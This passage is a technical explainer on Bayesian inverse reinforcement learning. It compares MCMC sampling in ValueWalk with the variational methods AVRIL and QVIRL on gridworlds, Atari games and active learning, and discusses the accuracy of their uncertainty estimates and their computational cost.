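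Whether planning or exploring the space of rewards takes more computation depends on the numbers of states and unknowns. A chain over three reward weights mixes quickly even in an environment with a million cells, so planning takes nearly all the time. When every state has its own reward, ValueWalk removes the planning but still has to explore one dimension per state. Video games are hard in both respects because there are too many possible screens to list, and the standard convolutional network for Atari games has more than a million weights, compared with about 900 in ValueWalk's Lunar Lander network.

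### Replacing the chain with an optimisation

Variational inference approximates the posterior with a distribution from a simple family, such as the Gaussians, by adjusting its parameters to bring it as close to the posterior as possible. Optimising the parameters with gradient methods is usually much faster than sampling, but the result can be no more accurate than the best member of the family.

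The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. *X-KD* (2026), a paper on training one language model to imitate another, states the standard objective for rewards. The program chooses the distribution q that maximises

[average of log p(D | R) over q] - KL(q, prior).

The average favours rewards that explain the demonstrations, and the KL term keeps q close to the prior. If q can take any shape, the best q is the exact posterior.

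#### Why AVRIL's uncertainty is unreliable

AVRIL, the main baseline for ValueWalk in the control tasks, trains one network to output the mean and variance of the reward in each state and another to output a point estimate of the optimal Q-values. A penalty with weight lambda pushes the outputs of the two networks towards satisfying the Bellman equation.

A single set of Q-values is compatible with only one reward vector, so a strong penalty in AVRIL makes the reward distribution collapse to a point, while a weak penalty leaves it close to the prior. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) saw both effects in a nine-state gridworld. With the penalty weight lambda at 0.1, AVRIL's distribution was essentially the prior. At 0.2, its standard deviation was below 0.2 in five states, and at 0.5 it was below 0.001 in eight. By comparison, ValueWalk's samples had standard deviations between 40 and 64 in the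 affected states. Bajgar and colleagues found no guidance in the original AVRIL paper on how to choose lambda.

#### A distribution over Q-values

Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning (QVIRL), which Bajgar and colleagues published in August 2026, puts a joint Gaussian distribution on the optimal Q-values instead. In continuous environments, a neural network gives every state-action pair a mean, a standard deviation and a short list of coordinates, and pairs with similar coordinates have strongly correlated Q-values. The correlations matter because demonstrations constrain only the differences between Q-values in a state, so the overall level of those Q-values can remain very uncertain.

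QVIRL computes rewards from Q-values with the same rearranged Bellman equation as ValueWalk. The equation contains a maximum, and the maximum of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian, so QVIRL replaces the maximum with a Gaussian of approximately the right mean and variance, using a method Clark published in 1961. For example, the maximum of two independent standard normal variables has a mean of 0.56 and a variance of 0.68. A simpler version of QVIRL uses only the action with the highest mean, which here would give a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With gamma = 0.9, this version would overestimate the mean reward by 0.51.

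QVIRL also approximates the Boltzmann likelihood. For two actions whose Q-values differ by d on average, with variance v in the difference, the probability of the better action is about

1 / (1 + exp(-alpha d / sqrt(1 + 3 alpha^2 v / pi^2))),

where pi is the number 3.14. With alpha = 2 and d = 0.5, this gives 0.731 if the difference is known exactly and 0.66 if v = 1.

QVIRL's objective uses the logarithm of each action's average likelihood, whereas the standard objective uses the average of the logarithm. Its optimum would therefore not be the exact posterior, even with an unrestricted family of distributions. If the only possible reward vectors in the two-state example are (0,1), (0,0) and (1,0), with equal prior probabilities, their exact posterior probabilities after one observed move from state 0 are 48.7%, 33.3% and 17.9%. QVIRL's objective is highest at 47.6%, 31.5% and 20.9%. The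 error is small here, but more training would not remove it because it comes from the objective.

### How accurate is QVIRL?

Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL on 100 random 8-by-8 gridworlds, using 5,000 ValueWalk samples per gridworld as the reference. Every cell had its own Gaussian reward. The simulated expert followed the Boltzmann rule with alpha = 2 and supplied five demonstrations of up to five steps each. They gave AVRIL the transition probabilities, which the original version does not use, and chose the lambda that best matched ValueWalk on ten other gridworlds.

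Returns in the table are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy for the true reward scores 100. The last two rows give the average return over the worst 10% of ValueWalk's posterior samples.

| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% intervals | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Expert's action probabilities inside the 90% intervals | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
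| Distance from ValueWalk's reward distributions | 0 | 0.486 | 1.704 |
| True return of the policy for the mean reward | 75.4 | 70.8 | -22.2 |
| Worst-case return of the same policy | 59.9 | 49.0 | -86.3 |
| Worst-case return of a risk-averse policy | 62.1 | 49.7 | 14.0 |

The reward intervals are a weak test of QVIRL. The demonstrations contained at most 25 actions for 64 unknown rewards, so they gave little information about most cells. The prior alone would also cover 90% of the true rewards. With a standard deviation of 3, its average log density at the true reward would be about -2.52. ValueWalk and QVIRL scored only slightly better, at -2.43 and -2.44, while AVRIL scored -7.57, considerably worse than the prior.

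The policies are better evidence that QVIRL learned something useful. Its policy for the mean reward earned 70.8, close to ValueWalk's 75.4, while AVRIL's did worse than a random policy. The distance between reward distributions also supports this. It measures how far, on average, probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, so 0.486 is modest compared with the prior's standard deviation. However, QVIRL's predicted action probabilities were not much closer to ValueWalk's than AVRIL's were, with distances of 0.207 and 0.250 on a scale from 0 to 1.

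QVIRL is weaker at describing bad outcomes. Its risk-averse policy, designed to do well in the worst 10% of cases, improved the worst-case return by only 0.7, which is within the margin of error. It also lowered the average return over ValueWalk's samples from 106.4 to 89.6. ValueWalk's ordinary policy had a better worst-case return than QVIRL's risk-averse one. This comparison favours ValueWalk because its samples define the worst cases, but Bajgar and colleagues also suspect that QVIRL represents the extremes of the posterior less accurately than the mean.

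The reference itself may be slightly off, since ValueWalk's coverage of 88.8% is three standard errors below 90%. The chains may not have explored the whole posterior, and Bajgar and colleagues report no R-hat or effective sample size for them. The shortfall may also have arisen because the cells with the highest rewards in the gridworlds were terminal, which the prior did not take into account.

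Bajgar, Abate and Gatsis worked on both ValueWalk and QVIRL and also prepared the modified version of AVRIL. No independent comparison of the three methods seems to have appeared yet.

### Learning from Atari screens

Bajgar and colleagues also trained QVIRL on two Atari games, with 20 expert trajectories per game. The input was a stack of four 84-by-84-pixel greyscale images. They compared it with IQ-Learn, which learns a single estimate of a softened Q-function, and with behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy the expert's actions directly.

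| Method | Pong: score | Space Invaders: score |
|---|---|---|
| QVIRL | 19.7 | 701 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | 740 |
| Behaviour cloning | 19.1 | 597 |
| AVRIL | -5.2 | 658 |

QVIRL roughly matched IQ-Learn, which does not learn a distribution over rewards. Training QVIRL on one graphics card took about 90 minutes for Pong and seven hours for Space Invaders. QVIRL's image network was trained together with the rest of the model, whereas Bayesian REX reduces each screen to features before it samples.

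No sampler can produce a reference posterior for these games, so the scores do not show whether QVIRL's uncertainty is accurate. Its log-likelihood for held-out expert actions in Pong was -2.09, much better than IQ-Learn's -12.43. But if these figures are averages per action, guessing uniformly among Pong's six actions would score higher, at -1.79, which would mean that QVIRL is still too confident in some of its wrong predictions.

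In continuous environments and games, the width of QVIRL's posterior also depends on a coefficient that the user chooses. QVIRL cannot compute the KL term over all states in these settings, so it uses batches of observed transitions and multiplies the result by the coefficient. A larger coefficient keeps the distribution closer to the prior. Bajgar and colleagues mention this coefficient when they describe the method, but elsewhere they list the need to tune lambda as a weakness of AVRIL alone. The two coefficients have different roles. Still, QVIRL needs no such coefficient on gridworlds, so its good results there do not show that its uncertainty is right in Atari.

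### Choosing the next demonstration

Active learning relies heavily on the spread of the posterior. After each demonstration, the program chooses the state where the expert should start the next one. It can do this by simulating an expert for each sampled reward function. A starting state is informative if these simulated experts would behave differently there. If the posterior is too narrow, they all behave alike and no starting state seems informative.

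*PAC Apprenticeship Learning* used PolicyWalk and ValueWalk for this reason, both with the No-U-Turn sampler. The program started a new chain after every query, with 100 warm-up steps and 200 to 1,000 draws. Choosing the next query took almost no time in comparison. A run of 150 queries on the largest grid takes about 12 hours, at five minutes per chain.

Starting a new chain after each query is simple but probably wasteful. The program already has the Q-values for its old draws, so it could weight each draw by the likelihood of the expert's new actions without any more planning. In the two-state example, suppose half the draws are at (0,1) and half at (1,0). After one more observed move, their weights are 0.731 and 0.269, and the effective sample size falls by only 18%. Five equally informative actions would reduce it by 62% if the losses multiplied. The program could reuse its draws for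 a few short queries and run a new chain when the effective sample size became too small.

Bajgar and colleagues tried AVRIL in the same experiments but rejected it because they found its uncertainty estimates unreliable for active learning, though they gave no figures. Later tests of QVIRL on random gridworlds, with up to 30 queries, provided some evidence for this. AVRIL stopped improving after about ten queries, while QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk. Because AVRIL has no distribution over Q-values, the program also had to sample rewards from it and run value iteration on each one, which brought back the planning step.

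For larger problems, the group has been moving away from sampling. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* timed PolicyWalk on grids of increasing size, identified Bayesian inference as the likely bottleneck, and predicted that continuous environments would need variational methods. In Lunar Lander, the variational method QVIRL chose more useful starting states than random selection, but there was no sampled posterior for comparison.

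### When is sampling worth the cost?

For a small environment with known transition probabilities, sampling may take no longer than variational inference. At ValueWalk's measured speeds, 400 effective draws for a 64-cell grid would take about five minutes. QVIRL took between two and 15 minutes per run on everything except Atari. The timings come from different computers, but speed is not a strong reason to accept an approximation for a problem this small. The gap is much wider in Lunar Lander, where ValueWalk needed hours.

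Sampling is also useful when a Gaussian would misrepresent the posterior. In ValueWalk's nine-state gridworld, the posterior over the obstacle's reward was strongly skewed, and the joint posterior for some pairs of rewards had a sharp boundary. A planner that must avoid rare disasters depends on the tails of the posterior, where QVIRL was weakest, though the difference may not affect a planner that uses only the average reward.

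A Gaussian approximation makes a more serious error when the demonstrations have two separate explanations. In the two-prize example, the posterior has peaks at (3,0) and (0,3). The standard variational objective heavily penalises placing probability in the near-empty region between them, so the best Gaussian will usually cover one peak and miss the other. A single MCMC chain can also miss a peak, but comparing several chains can reveal this.

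Bajgar and colleagues (2024) argue that samplers are useful even when a faster method will do the final job, because a developer can first sample a small problem and use the shape of the posterior to choose a family of distributions for variational inference. In the later work on QVIRL, for example, ValueWalk's samples of the state values in a nine-state gridworld were closer to Gaussian than its samples of the rewards, many of which were skewed. This supports QVIRL's choice to model values with a Gaussian and compute the rewards from them.

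A sampled reference can also reveal errors in the reward distribution that are not apparent from a policy's performance. AVRIL came close to expert performance in Lunar Lander with 15 trajectories, yet in small gridworlds its reward distribution was worse than the prior. A useful check would compare the policies for bad outcomes as well as the means, and would run several chains to make sure that the reference had converged. Agreement on a small grid is only partial evidence that a larger version of the method works, because the larger version may rely on a neural network, sampled transitions and a hand-chosen weight that the small test never used.
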